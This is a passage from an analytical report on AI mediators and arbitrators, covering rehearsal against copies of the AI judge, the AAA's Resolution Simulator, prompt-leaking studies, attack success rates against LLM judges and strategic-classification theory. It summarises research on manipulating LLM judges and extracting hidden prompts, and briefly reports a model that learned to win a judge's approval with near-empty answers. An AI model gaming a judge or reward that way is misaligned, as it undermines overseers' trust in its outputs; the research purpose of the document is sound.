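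Each advocate wrote its argument without seeing how any judge reacted, and Suttle and Lillis compared arguments by different advocates rather than many drafts by the same one. Their results therefore don't give a value for *σ*. They do show that presentation affects the verdicts of every model tested, and that a party can gain an advantage just by using a better model to write its submission.

#### Legal content or rhetorical form?

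Some of that advantage may be legitimate. An advocate who finds a point of law that the other side missed helps the judge decide well, but phrasing the same point more smoothly does not. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effects of legal content and smooth phrasing by giving some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If legal content were decisive, this should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. Judges became less persuadable in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

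Suttle and Lillis then had the same model argue against itself, giving the summary to only one side. The informed side won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only one result was individually significant. Content evidently mattered, though the match-ups all used the same 15 cases and so are not independent confirmations. The judges were also generally easier to persuade on American cases than on Irish ones. Because models probably know more American law, Suttle and Lillis read this as further evidence that models respond to legal substance, but the difference between jurisdictions was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons.

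Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of a case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, though the model judges consistently did. Something in GPT-4o's arguments counted against them with the model judges but not with the graduates. A party with a practice copy of the mediator could find and exploit such a feature without being able to say what it was.

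The models also differed in how often they favored the side that made more separate arguments. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 3 Pro found for that side in only 43% of trials, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 59%. This is a correlation, since a side with a strong case may have more to say, but every judge saw the same arguments, so the two models did judge differently. A contractor who rehearsed on Qwen for a mediator that runs on Gemini might learn to make his submission worse, which is a practical reason why *r* would be lower for a surrogate.

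Suttle and Lillis also showed some AI judges their own earlier answer followed by an argument against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55% of the time, against 11% when it saw the same kind of argument without its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 on its low reasoning setting changed its answer less often when it saw its earlier one, 6% of the time against 19%. A mediator like Adri can follow a rejected proposal with another, so the outcome could depend a good deal on how readily the model abandons its last proposal. A party with a copy of the system could find out in an afternoon whether objecting helps.

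### The AAA's Resolution Simulator

The American Arbitration Association already offers parties a rehearsal tool, the Resolution Simulator, which it announced in March 2026 for construction disputes. Its product page, *Resolution Simulator*, lists an August launch date and adds commercial cases decided on documents, except international disputes and disputes between insurers and healthcare providers.

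In the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, one party uploads the materials for both sides: claims, counterclaims, evidence and legal authority. The software identifies and summarises the issues, and the party corrects the summaries. The software then produces an analysis of each issue, with citations to the record, and a simulated decision. No human arbitrator reviews or edits the result, according to the association's overview sheet, *Resolution Simulator Powered by the AI Arbitrator* (2026).

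In a real case the AAA keeps the equivalent documents from the parties, so a party can learn more about how the AI reasons from a rehearsal than from the arbitration itself. The written reasons also make each run more useful than the formula assumes. The contractor in the earlier calculation picks drafts by score alone, but a simulator user can read that the claim failed because it lacked written approval and work on that point. He may then look for an email in which the owner approved the work, or he may only reword his account of her text message until the analysis changes.

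The simulator's decision will not match the award exactly, because the award also depends on the other party's real submissions and on the human arbitrator's changes to the draft. The more often the arbitrator departs from the draft, the less reliably a practice result predicts the award.

How closely a rehearsal matches the real proceeding also depends on when it happens. The AAA mostly promotes the tool for use before filing, when a party has to write the opponent's case as well as their own. But the product page also mentions use during an arbitration, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine* treats it as a tool for that stage, because both sides' materials exist by then. A claimant preparing his final reply could load the whole record.

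The public pages set few limits on any of this. They list no price, no cap on the number of runs and no duty to tell the other side, and interested parties have to request a demonstration. They don't specify whether a user may revise a filing and rerun it until the decision improves. The closest thing to a rule is in the American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center* (2025), the terms for the platform that runs the AI Arbitrator. Users agree not to "probe, circumvent, or reverse engineer the Platform or any AI system". The AAA issued those terms four months before it announced the simulator, and they concern filed cases.

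It would be awkward for the American Arbitration Association (AAA) to argue that running a hundred variants of a statement is probing, because it recommends the simulator for "testing strategies" and tells visitors to its AI Arbitrator page that the tool can help them "prepare a winning strategy before filing". Dechert advises clients to use the simulator to "trial-run their dispute packages". Customer contracts may contain limits that the public pages leave out, and an operator could cap the runs. In its published material, though, the AAA markets rehearsal as a service and has not addressed tuning.

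One good reason to let parties rehearse is that a contractor who learns in advance that his text message isn't enough to win the claim may settle or drop it, which spares the café owner a case. But a company with hundreds of similar disputes could run them all through the simulator, file the ones it wins there and quietly settle the rest. Even if every submission were honest and none had been tuned to the system, the cases that reached the arbitrator would be those in which the system tended to favour the company.

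### What lawyers already do

Before an important hearing, lawyers often hold a moot court, a practice argument in front of colleagues or retired judges acting as the court. Georgetown University's Supreme Court Institute holds moot courts for lawyers in nearly every case before the US Supreme Court. Parties to an arbitration sometimes pay for a mock hearing before a panel of stand-ins. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath of the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, writing in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, suggest that an AI arbitrator might be used for these rehearsals.

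Lawyers also study the person who will decide their case. Before agreeing to an arbitrator, they read whatever past awards they can get and ask colleagues who have appeared before him. Large firms with many cases have the best information because most awards are confidential. For judges, whose decisions are public, companies sell analytics on how often a named judge grants a type of motion and how long she takes to rule.

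Article 33 of France's March 2019 justice reform law forbids reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. A breach can bring up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that such profiling could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing their court strategically. The ban doesn't cover arbitrators, and people may still analyse decisions without attributing them to named judges.

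The French worry about pressure does not apply to an AI mediator, because nobody can put pressure on a language model. The worry about strategic choice does apply, since a company that knows which model version favours it can specify that version in its contracts. France also still allows lawyers to rehearse a case before colleagues as often as those colleagues are willing to listen.

The selection formula lets us compare these practices with an exact copy. A moot court lets an advocate try perhaps three versions of an argument, in front of people who are not the judge. With the same *σ* of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the best of three gains about 0.2 points, less than a fifth of the 1.13 points from 100 drafts on an exact copy. Reading an arbitrator's past awards tells the advocate more about that arbitrator, which should raise the correlation, but the advocate can't test a new draft on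 an old award. Human preparation can offer many trials or a close match to the decision-maker, but usually offers little of either. An exact copy offers both and requires some computing time.

### Degree or kind?

One argument that this is a difference of degree is that adversarial procedure has always rewarded preparation. Better advocates win more often before human judges too, and rules of procedure have never tried to prevent it, apart from limits such as page counts. No one knows whether models are easier to sway than judges. Suttle and Lillis didn't test senior lawyers or judges on their cases, and they list that comparison as future work. If human arbitrators followed the better advocate 75% of the time, a model that did so 61% of the time would be an improvement, even with rehearsal.

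A copy of the mediator can also help the weaker party. The café owner can't afford a moot before retired judges, or a lawyer for a $6,000 dispute. Rehearsing with a free copy would show her that she had left out the quote's fixed price or the photographs of the cracked tiles.

Those who see a difference in kind can point out that no litigant has ever had a duplicate of the judge. A practice judge's bad reaction to an argument is some evidence of how people in general will take it, but a copy's reaction is evidence about one system, including faults that no human reader shares. The advocate who listens to colleagues therefore tends to drift towards arguments that reasonable people accept, while the contractor who selects on the copy drifts towards whatever the model rewards, including where the model is wrong. A colleague on a mock panel would also notice by the tenth version that only the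 wording had changed, which the copy can't do because it starts fresh each time.

This second argument is the stronger one when the system has quirks, and the evidence from Suttle and Lillis suggests that it does: swapping the order of the parties changes verdicts, and the models marked down GPT-4o's arguments for something that two lawyers didn't mind. The argument weakens if the mediator scores equally good drafts alike. In the formula, the gain shrinks to zero as *σ* does. The difference between rehearsing against a copy and rehearsing in a moot court therefore depends partly on the particular mediator, and an operator who reduced *σ* would also weaken the objection to disclosure.

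The gain also matters less if both sides get it. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers of Reed Smith, also writing in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, expect parties to test arguments on "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator, and warn that the parties with the most sophisticated tools may gain a procedural advantage. They don't assume that the system is disclosed, so this inequality could also arise under secrecy.

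Whether disclosure makes it worse depends on what the less experienced party does. Suppose, with the same illustrative numbers, that the outcome turns on the difference between the two sides' scores, and that the contractor tests 100 drafts. His net advantage in points would be:

| What the café owner does | Both sides have only a surrogate (*r* = 0.5) | Both sides have an exact copy (*r* = 0.9) |
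|---|---|---|
| Files her first draft | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Tests 10 drafts | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Tests 100 drafts | 0 | 0 |

Disclosure narrows the gap only if it changes what she does. If she would behave the same way in either case, it nearly doubles his advantage unless she matches his effort. To rehearse under secrecy, she would have to know that surrogates exist, choose one and write instructions for it, so she might well file her first draft and face a gap of 0.63. If the operator gave her a working copy with a simple page for pasting in her statement, she might test ten drafts, and the gap would fall to 0.44.

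A bare prompt on a website would probably not have that effect on someone with one dispute. The contractor, who has several invoices a year, would learn to use it. The AAA's simulator is closer to something the customer could use because it requires no prompt-writing, but its product page lists the intended users as legal teams, businesses and counsel. She does run a business, but she would have to request a demonstration first, for a dispute over a $6,000 floor.

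## How much protection does a secret configuration give?

The comparison between a surrogate and an exact copy assumed that an operator can limit the contractor to the surrogate by publishing nothing. Cryptographers have distrusted that kind of assumption since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie militaire*. One of his six requirements for a military cipher, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could capture it without doing any harm. Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version: security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public. A key is a short secret value that two correspondents feed into the cipher. Claude Shannon later reduced the idea to "The enemy knows the system being used", which cryptographers call Shannon's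 maxim.

Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. A few correspondents can keep a method secret for a few weeks, but an army cannot, because every officer who encodes messages has to know it, and sooner or later someone will sell it, lose the manual or be captured. Replacing the method then means retraining everyone, while replacing a key takes minutes. Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to memorise the key and change it whenever they liked.

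### What could an operator replace after a leak?

An AI mediator that thousands of parties use for years has the same problem as the army. The operator's engineers know the prompt, and so may the consultants who helped build the system and anyone who has since left either job. The parties may also be able to extract the prompt themselves. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of 1,200 commercial applications revealed their hidden prompts to determined users, although about half of the leaked prompts contained instructions to keep them confidential. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, lists prompt leakage among the main risks for such applications and advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret. A documents-only system like the AAA's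 probably leaks less easily, because the applications in the study converse freely with their users.

A leak would matter less if the operator could replace what had leaked, as an army can change its encryption keys without changing its messages. One problem is that replacing the model or prompt can change the decisions. The Kleros comparison showed that a new model version can change who wins. An operator who switched models or rewrote the prompt after every suspected leak might decide the café dispute one way in March and another in May. The operator would also have to measure the system's error profile again each time, meaning how often it errs, in which direction and for which groups.

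There are also too few models for secrecy to give much protection. Perhaps a few dozen could plausibly run a commercial mediator, whereas a 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values. The Verge has reported that the AAA built its system on OpenAI's models, which shortens the list for that system.

Finally, a partly correct guess at the prompt is still useful, whereas an encryption key with one wrong digit produces gibberish. Someone who guesses most of the prompt gets a mostly accurate rehearsal, because the correlation *r* in the selection formula rises gradually as the stand-in improves.

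Even a perfectly kept prompt would not protect a mediator as well as a secret key protects a good modern cipher. Without the key, the best known attacks on the cipher would take longer than anyone can wait, so its users can state in advance what an enemy cannot do. The mediator's operator can't do the same, because the mediator has to read the contractor's statement and let it affect the outcome. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that encryption and digital signatures do not help when the manipulative text is part of a genuine submission from an authorised person. The contractor also doesn't need to know the configuration to write persuasively. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's trials never saw how any judge reacted, and the better ones still won more often. Secrecy can remove only the extra gain from rehearsing on the mediator's actual model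 and prompt.

A mediator's closest equivalent to a cryptographic key is a random choice that the system makes after both sides have filed, such as which of several tested models will handle the case. An operator could publish the options and keep only the choice secret, a design that a later section examines.

### Secrecy as one layer among several

Few security specialists would call secrecy worthless. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) defend their profession's preference for openness but accept that hiding a design can add protection. If a team builds in every good defence it knows and then keeps the design secret, attackers have to work out how the system functions before they can look for weaknesses. Hall and colleagues object to secrecy as the main protection because it encourages a false sense of safety. They add that, over decades, opacity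 has tended to produce weaker systems. In the full version of the paper, they explain that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, so hiding a flawed system does not stop a malicious person from finding the flaw.

Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on who else has to do the extra work it creates for attackers. In 2004, Peter Swire, an American law professor, proposed a model that compares how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Publishing the code of widely used software tends to help defenders more, since attackers can find many flaws by experiment anyway and every user benefits from the repairs. Publishing the route of a military convoy helps only attackers. Some information, such as early warning of a newly found flaw, helps both a good deal, so it may be sensible to share it within a limited group.

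A mediator's configuration helps both defenders and attackers. The café owner needs it to look for bias, and the contractor can practise on a copy of the mediator. The attacker-defender model is hard to apply here, though, because it assumes that we can tell the two apart. The contractor may well believe that he is owed the $6,000, and the café owner could also use a copy to tune her statement.

In Swire's model, hiding a defence works best when attacks are few, when attackers learn little from each attempt and don't talk to one another, and when the defender can change the defence between attempts. A covered pit, for example, will catch the first intruder, but others will walk round it once word gets out. Secrecy is therefore a weak protection in dispute resolution, because it works best against the party least likely to game the system. The café owner has one dispute, so a secret configuration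 stays secret from her. A company with hundreds of disputes a year makes many attempts, keeps records of them and hires lawyers who act for similar companies.

Hall and colleagues apply a lesson from security engineering to AI: outsiders can find faults that the builders miss, but this helps only if the builders let them look and then fix what they report. Many AI companies' terms of service discourage such research, and the AAA's ban on probing its platform could have the same effect. Security researchers now usually report a flaw privately and publish it after a delay, and a mediator's operator could invite them to do the same. The café owner won't look for flaws, but consumer groups or academics might.

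Builders should also state which threats their system does not withstand. An operator could do this without disclosing any of its prompt. It could announce, for example, that it has never tested the mediator against a party who tried a hundred drafts on another model. That would be useful to the café owner and would tell the contractor little that he couldn't guess.

They also list differences between AI and ordinary security, and two of these favour withholding. First, software engineers can usually publish a design without publishing the private data that passes through it, but a trained model partly contains its data. If the model was trained on the AAA's construction awards, releasing it might expose details of confidential cases. Second, disclosing the measures a system optimises or scores by can make them easier to game. For example, a rubric that rewards dated photographs may work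 less well once every claimant knows to produce some. They write that the idea that disclosure could make a system less useful "does not have a good analogue in security". But they also warn that anyone who analyses a system without seeing its measures will probably understand it badly, and they do not resolve this conflict.

### An experiment on hiding one fact

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what a defender gains by hiding a single fact about its system. They tested image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier label a dog as a cat by changing the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. In their study, the attacker has no access to the target classifier. He prepares the picture on a substitute classifier and submits it once,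 much as a party files one statement.

The hidden fact is whether the defender has chosen a "defended" model, meaning one with protection against such pictures. The study used nine published attacks and 181 models, 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. Some of the models sort tiny pictures into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 collection) and the others sort photographs into a thousand (ImageNet). The table shows how often the targets mislabelled pictures, averaged over the nine attacks.

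| Target | No attack | Attacker prepared on an undefended model | Attacker prepared on a defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6% | 77% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24% | 57% | 32% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28% | 30% | 33% |

On average, attackers did better when their surrogate matched the defender's choice. The difference was large against an undefended target, but against a defended one, matching added only about six points on CIFAR-10 and less than three on ImageNet. These averages understate the benefit to a real attacker, who would use the best method available. One of the strongest attacks added 3.4 points of error on defended CIFAR-10 models when it used an undefended surrogate and 17.2 points when it used a defended one. Two of the weaker attacks went against the pattern on ImageNet. The robustness of the defended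 surrogate hardly mattered, so the benefit came from having the right type of model.

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. If the defender keeps its choice secret, both sides in effect choose at once. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. If the defender announces its choice, the attacker can respond to it, in what economists call a Stackelberg game. The harm from transparency is the attacker's extra success in the Stackelberg game compared with the secret one.

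With one of the attacks on ImageNet, an undefended target mislabels 58.16% of pictures if the attacker's surrogate matches and 34.84% if it doesn't. A defended target mislabels 36.41% if the surrogate matches and 30.01% if it doesn't. A defender who has to announce a choice will announce the defended model and accept 36.41%. One who can keep quiet does slightly better by using the undefended model now and then. If it does so with probability *q*, the attacker can expect

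58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) from an undefended surrogate, or
34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) from a defended one.

When *q* is 0.2153, the error rate is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. Keeping the configuration secret has lowered the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Transparency made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, transparency made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

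Fenaux and colleagues correctly conclude that even so small a disclosure can damage security. But in their set-up announcing could never beat secrecy, because a defender who announced had to commit to one fixed choice. Their result adds the size of the loss, which is small. The loss would disappear if the defender could announce the odds instead. A defender who publicly promised to use an undefended model 21.53% of the time, and hid only each draw, would hold the attacker to the same 36.07%. In this example only the draw has to be secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

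None of this sets an upper limit on the harm from publishing a mediator's configuration. The experiment disclosed only the answer to one yes-or-no question, while an operator might disclose the exact model and the full prompt. Fenaux and colleagues excluded attackers with that much access, reasoning that companies guard their models and can limit how often anyone queries them. An operator who gives out practice copies loses both protections.

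For text judges, the study shows that a single submission prepared on a stand-in can succeed, that a closer match between the stand-in and the real judge helps, and that even one design fact is useful to an attacker. It can't show how large these effects are. A picture of a dog has a correct label, so every successful attack produces an error, whereas a rewritten statement may deserve its better result. The image attacker also has to keep his changes invisible, while the contractor can rewrite his whole statement. However, the café owner will usually read that statement, or at least a summary, and can object. The image experiments include no one in her role.

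### How much text judges depend on what the attacker knows

Tests of language models as judges come closer, though most use general writing, code or mathematics. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, two of which varied what the attacker had to work with. The figures below are the share of attempts in which manipulated text got the result the attacker wanted.

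| Study | Condition | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Prepared on the judge itself (four open models) | 89–99% |
| Shi and colleagues | Prepared on a small open model, used on Claude 3 Sonnet | 88% |
| Shi and colleagues | Prepared on the same small model, used on GPT-4 | 79% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Prepared on one open model, used on another | 50–63% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Open models as judges, all attacks | 50–68% |
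| Maloyan and Namiot | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges | 27–44% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | A committee of seven different models | 10–19% |

In the first study, attackers succeeded around 90% of the time, and having only a small free model lowered that rate by 1 to 20 percentage points. Hiding the judge's identity would have lowered it by no more than that. In the second, the choice of judge made a larger difference, and the committee did better than any single defence. Attackers evaded each single defence 32% to 67% of the time. However, Al Masoud and colleagues also describe a type of attack that failed on every model except the one it was built for, and secrecy would stop that type altogether. The commercial models in both studies are several generations old.

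In a wider comparison, Li and colleagues applied 15 kinds of manipulation to answers they knew to be poor. The most successful kind used no feedback from the judge and no knowledge of its configuration. It raised the poor answer's score about 95% of the time, and the judge chose the poor answer over a good one 51% of the time. Methods that adjusted the text using the judge's responses did less well when the judge had to choose between answers, and methods that relied on the inner workings of another model transferred badly.

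This suggests that knowing the configuration matters less than one might fear, but two limits of the experiment make that knowledge look less valuable. Li and colleagues gave each adaptive method a fixed number of attempts, and a patient attacker could make more. They also left to future work the case of an attacker who knows the system prompt and the filters and designs text to get past them. Publishing the configuration would create this kind of attacker.

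The type of question mattered too. Averaged over several judges and manipulations, the judges chose the poor answer in 70% to 74% of comparisons when the task was summarising text or code, and in 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. The café dispute involves both types. The owner can point to the page to show whether the quote mentions levelling, but what she meant by "do whatever it needs" has no definite answer, and the contractor's wording is more likely to sway the mediator there.

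#### The wording of the prompt

The judge's instructions changed the results more than the attacker's access did. Li and colleagues tested the same models on the same manipulated translations with different published judging prompts. Under one kind of manipulation, Mistral-7B, a small open model, chose the poor translation 38% of the time with a bare prompt, 96% with a more elaborate one, and 14% with a third that Li and colleagues had revised for robustness. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, never chose the poor translation with the same elaborate prompt, but chose it 73% of the time with a prompt from Google. These figures include ordinary mistakes as well as successful manipulation, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such large differences.

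So a party who learns both the model and the prompt may learn that the combination is weak. This gives the operator a reason to hide a weak combination, but a better reason to test and change it. Compared with the elaborate prompt, the revised prompt cut the average failure rate over three kinds of manipulation from 62% to 18% for Mistral and from 15% to 4% for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B. Such an improvement would not disappear as soon as the prompt leaked, although a party who had read the prompt might find new ways around it.

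The revision did not do better on every model. On OpenChat, the model Li and colleagues tuned it on, it let through 6% on average, compared with 2% for the elaborate prompt it was meant to replace. An operator would have to run such tests on its own model with its own kind of case, and repeat them whenever it changed either.

### What a repeat player learns from outcomes

A party who brings many cases can study a hidden system through its results. Li and colleagues tried something similar on PAI-Judge, an Alibaba Cloud scoring service whose model versions, prompts, rules for combining scores and defences are undisclosed. Standard manipulations of a flawed answer barely moved its scores. A program then revised the answer repeatedly, guided only by the scores, but this didn't produce a stable gain either. The average of the service's detailed scores reached about 8 out of 10 only when they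 combined these revisions with another change that also added nothing of substance. With slightly different versions of that change, the average was as low as 3.

This was a single example, as Li and colleagues stress, and the scores varied so much that the attacker could not easily steer them. Still, hiding everything except the score did not protect the service against someone who could query it repeatedly. Al Masoud and colleagues report a related result from model training. A model whose only reward was a judge's approval learned on its own to give answers with almost no content, which the judge accepted.

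Both cases needed many verdicts, while a mediator gives a party only a few per dispute. Fenaux and colleagues remark that limiting queries mostly defeats attackers who learn by querying a system, and a filing fee has that effect. At $2,500 a claim, nobody will file a hundred versions of one floor dispute with the AAA. A simulator that parties may run as often as they like removes the limit, even if the operator never publishes the prompt.

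Without a simulator, the party has to learn from real disputes, and the number of disputes it needs can be estimated. Suppose it wants to know whether one way of arranging a statement wins a larger share of the claim than another. By the usual statistical standards, it needs roughly

16 × (*s*/*d*)² results for each version,

where *d* is the difference it hopes to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the results. Take a difference of 10 percentage points. Real disputes differ in their merits, so the share awarded might have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the party would need 100 disputes for each version, or 200 in all. On a private copy it could run the same file every time. If the results then varied by only 5 points, four runs of each version would do. These spreads are guesses, but the contrast does not depend much on the exact values.

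A company with 1,000 disputes a year would have its 200 results in about ten weeks. The contractor, with perhaps five a year, would need 40 years, and the café owner will never have them. With a published copy, all three could find the answer in an evening. This weakens the case for secrecy considerably, because secrecy keeps the contractor and the café owner from practicing but only slows down the largest companies. Those companies would have to experiment on live cases, though, and some would not risk it.

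A party can learn more from each case with Adri, because it can explain why it rejected a proposal and see how the next one changes. The other side's private reasons also affect the next proposal, so a party learns less from a single mediation than the number of proposals suggests.

Large users can also improve their surrogate by running closed cases through several public models and keeping the one whose answers best match the real results. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 disagreed on 11 of Kleros's 99 cases, so a set of 50 closed cases would contain five or six on which two such candidates differ. If the hidden system used one of them with similar instructions, its results would probably match that model's on most of those cases. An unusual prompt or a human arbitrator who edits the system's drafts would make the comparison less reliable. If the exercise raised the correlation between surrogate and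 mediator from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain from testing 100 drafts in the earlier illustration would rise from 0.63 to 0.88 points, halfway to the 1.13 from an exact copy.

An operator can make such lessons out of date by changing the configuration, just as Swire's defender can move the pit. The AAA already updates its software from time to time. Each update sets back the large users, who need new results before they can trust their surrogate again. It also sets back outsiders collecting evidence on whether the system is fair, who usually have far fewer cases to work with when they start again.

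## What does game theory say about publishing a decision rule?

An operator who expects parties to tune their submissions can still publish the configuration and make the mediator's standards stricter, so that a tuned submission wins no more than it should. Strategic classification, a branch of game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose), studies this response. It deals with decision rules whose subjects change their features once they know the rule. Most of its examples are loans, exams and university places, so its results need some testing before they apply to a dispute over a café floor.

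### Raising the pass mark

The standard model comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. A player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. A player called Contestant reads the rule and may change their features before Jury applies it, but every change has a cost. Write *f*(*y*) = 1 if the rule accepts someone with features *y* and −1 if it rejects them, and *c*(*x*, *y*) for the cost of changing from *x* to *y*. Contestant then picks the *y* that maximises

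*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis and parents find out, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more to them than rejection, so nobody makes a change that costs 2 or more. Jury wants its verdicts to match what people deserved on their original features.

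Suppose that exam candidates with a true score of 60 or more deserve to pass, and that coaching raises a candidate's mark without improving their ability. Each point of coaching costs a tenth of what a pass is worth to the candidate, so no one will pay for more than 10 points. If the examiner publishes a pass mark of 60, a candidate with a true score of 53 pays for seven points and passes. Everyone else with a true score above 50 also passes, paying for whatever coaching they need.

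The examiner can foresee this and publish a pass mark of 70. A candidate on 53 would then need 17 more points, which would take more effort than a pass is worth to her, so she makes no extra effort and fails. A candidate on 62 needs only eight more points and makes the effort. Everyone above 60 passes and nobody below 60 does, so the examiner gets the intended result with a public rule.

Hardt and colleagues prove that something similar works for a broad class of costs, those where the cost of a change is the difference between a value assigned to the end point and one assigned to the starting point. Jury then needs only to find the right threshold, which it can learn efficiently from past examples. Hardt and colleagues prefer this to secrecy because rules leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its outcomes, but they accept that the analysis may show secrecy to be necessary for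 some problems.

### The cost to people who deserved to pass

The candidate with a true score of 62 already deserved to pass, but the higher pass mark made her spend 80% of the value of a pass on coaching. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average amount that people who deserve acceptance would have to spend to get it. The exam figures below assume that true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

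| Published mark | Who passes | Wrong verdicts, as a share of all candidates | Social burden, in points of coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | True scores above 50 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | True scores above 55 | 5% | 0.3 |
| 70 | True scores above 60 | 0% | 1.25 |
| 75 | True scores above 65 | 5% | 2.8 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general, provided that looking more qualified always takes effort or money and looking less qualified takes neither. Any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also puts a greater burden on the qualified. Raising the pass mark beyond a certain point (70 here) reduces accuracy and increases the burden, so no examiner should do it. Between 60 and 70, the choice depends on what the decision is for. Milli and colleagues mention aid after a natural disaster, where the people who deserve help are least able to spend anything on proving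 it.

The burden also falls unevenly. If coaching costs one group twice as much, its members can afford only five points, and at a mark of 70 the qualified ones with true scores between 60 and 65 fail. Milli and colleagues show that the difference in burden between two such groups never shrinks as the mark rises. They also examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that, among borrowers who had repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so meeting a higher lending threshold would have been a greater burden for them. The gap in burden grew with the threshold for every cost per point they tried, though they assumed those costs and did not observe anyone trying to raise a score.

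In a dispute, the group that finds polished proof harder to produce is people like the café owner, who has no lawyer and has never written such a statement. If a mediator requires more polished proof from everyone to guard against parties who rehearse, she has to do the most extra work.

### The price of opacity

Hiding the rule might seem to spare everyone this expense, and a decider might expect a hardened rule to work even better if people also have to guess it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, tested that expectation. In their model the decider hardens the rule *f* against gaming, as the examiner did by choosing 70, but keeps it secret. People see some past cases with their outcomes, form a guess *f̂* of the rule, and adapt to the guess. Let *h*(*x*) be the verdict that a person with features *x* deserves, and Δ(*x*; *f̂*) the features that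 the person presents after adapting to the guess. The decider's error rate is

err(*f*, *f̂*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(Δ(*x*; *f̂*))],

and the price of opacity is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

One way to measure the effect of secrecy is to subtract the error rate when people know the rule from the error rate when they have to guess it. A positive difference means secrecy makes the decider less accurate.

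Suppose the exam's secret pass mark is 70 and the candidates believe it is 68. A candidate with a true score of 62 buys six points, reaches 68 and fails. A candidate with a true score of 69 thinks she is safe, buys nothing and also fails. Everyone with a true score between 60 and 70 fails, although they all deserved to pass and would have passed had they known the mark. The price of opacity is 10 percentage points, even though the candidates' guess was only two points off.

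If the candidates believe the mark is 72, the damage is smaller. Those between 60 and 62 think they can't pass, so they give up and fail, which lowers the pass rate by two percentage points. Those between 70 and 72 buy coaching they don't need.

A small mistake about the rule can do so much harm because people who adapt stop exactly where they think the line is. If the real line is slightly higher, they all fail. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people whose verdict depends on whether they know the rule is more than twice the published rule's error rate. They also show that all of these people would pass under the published rule but fail under the secret one. Secrecy corrects an error for those who didn't deserve to pass. The rest are qualified people near the line, and they lose the most.

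Secrecy can also reduce mistakes. Suppose the examiner never raised the mark from 60, and the candidates believe it is 58. Those who buy coaching stop at 58, so only candidates with true scores of 60 or more pass, and the secret rule makes no mistakes. If the same mark were published, everyone above 50 would pass. Secrecy therefore helps a decider who has made no allowance for gaming, but tends to hurt one who has. The AAA's published material doesn't address tuning, so an AI mediator may well have made no such allowance.

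Ghalme and colleagues also ran the comparison on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another. They used the platform's own risk rating to determine who deserved a loan, and simulated how applicants would adapt. When applicants had few past cases to learn from, they guessed the rule badly. Secrecy then lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points, and the secret rule refused roughly half of the qualified people whom the open rule would have approved. When applicants had 4,096 cases each, secrecy still lowered accuracy by about four points.

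The site also had a social network, which let them model what each user could have learned from friends and friends of friends. In one simulated case, a user would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged. Nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she formed a wrong idea of the rule, altered her application to fit it and was refused. A better-connected user guessed correctly that she didn't need to change anything.

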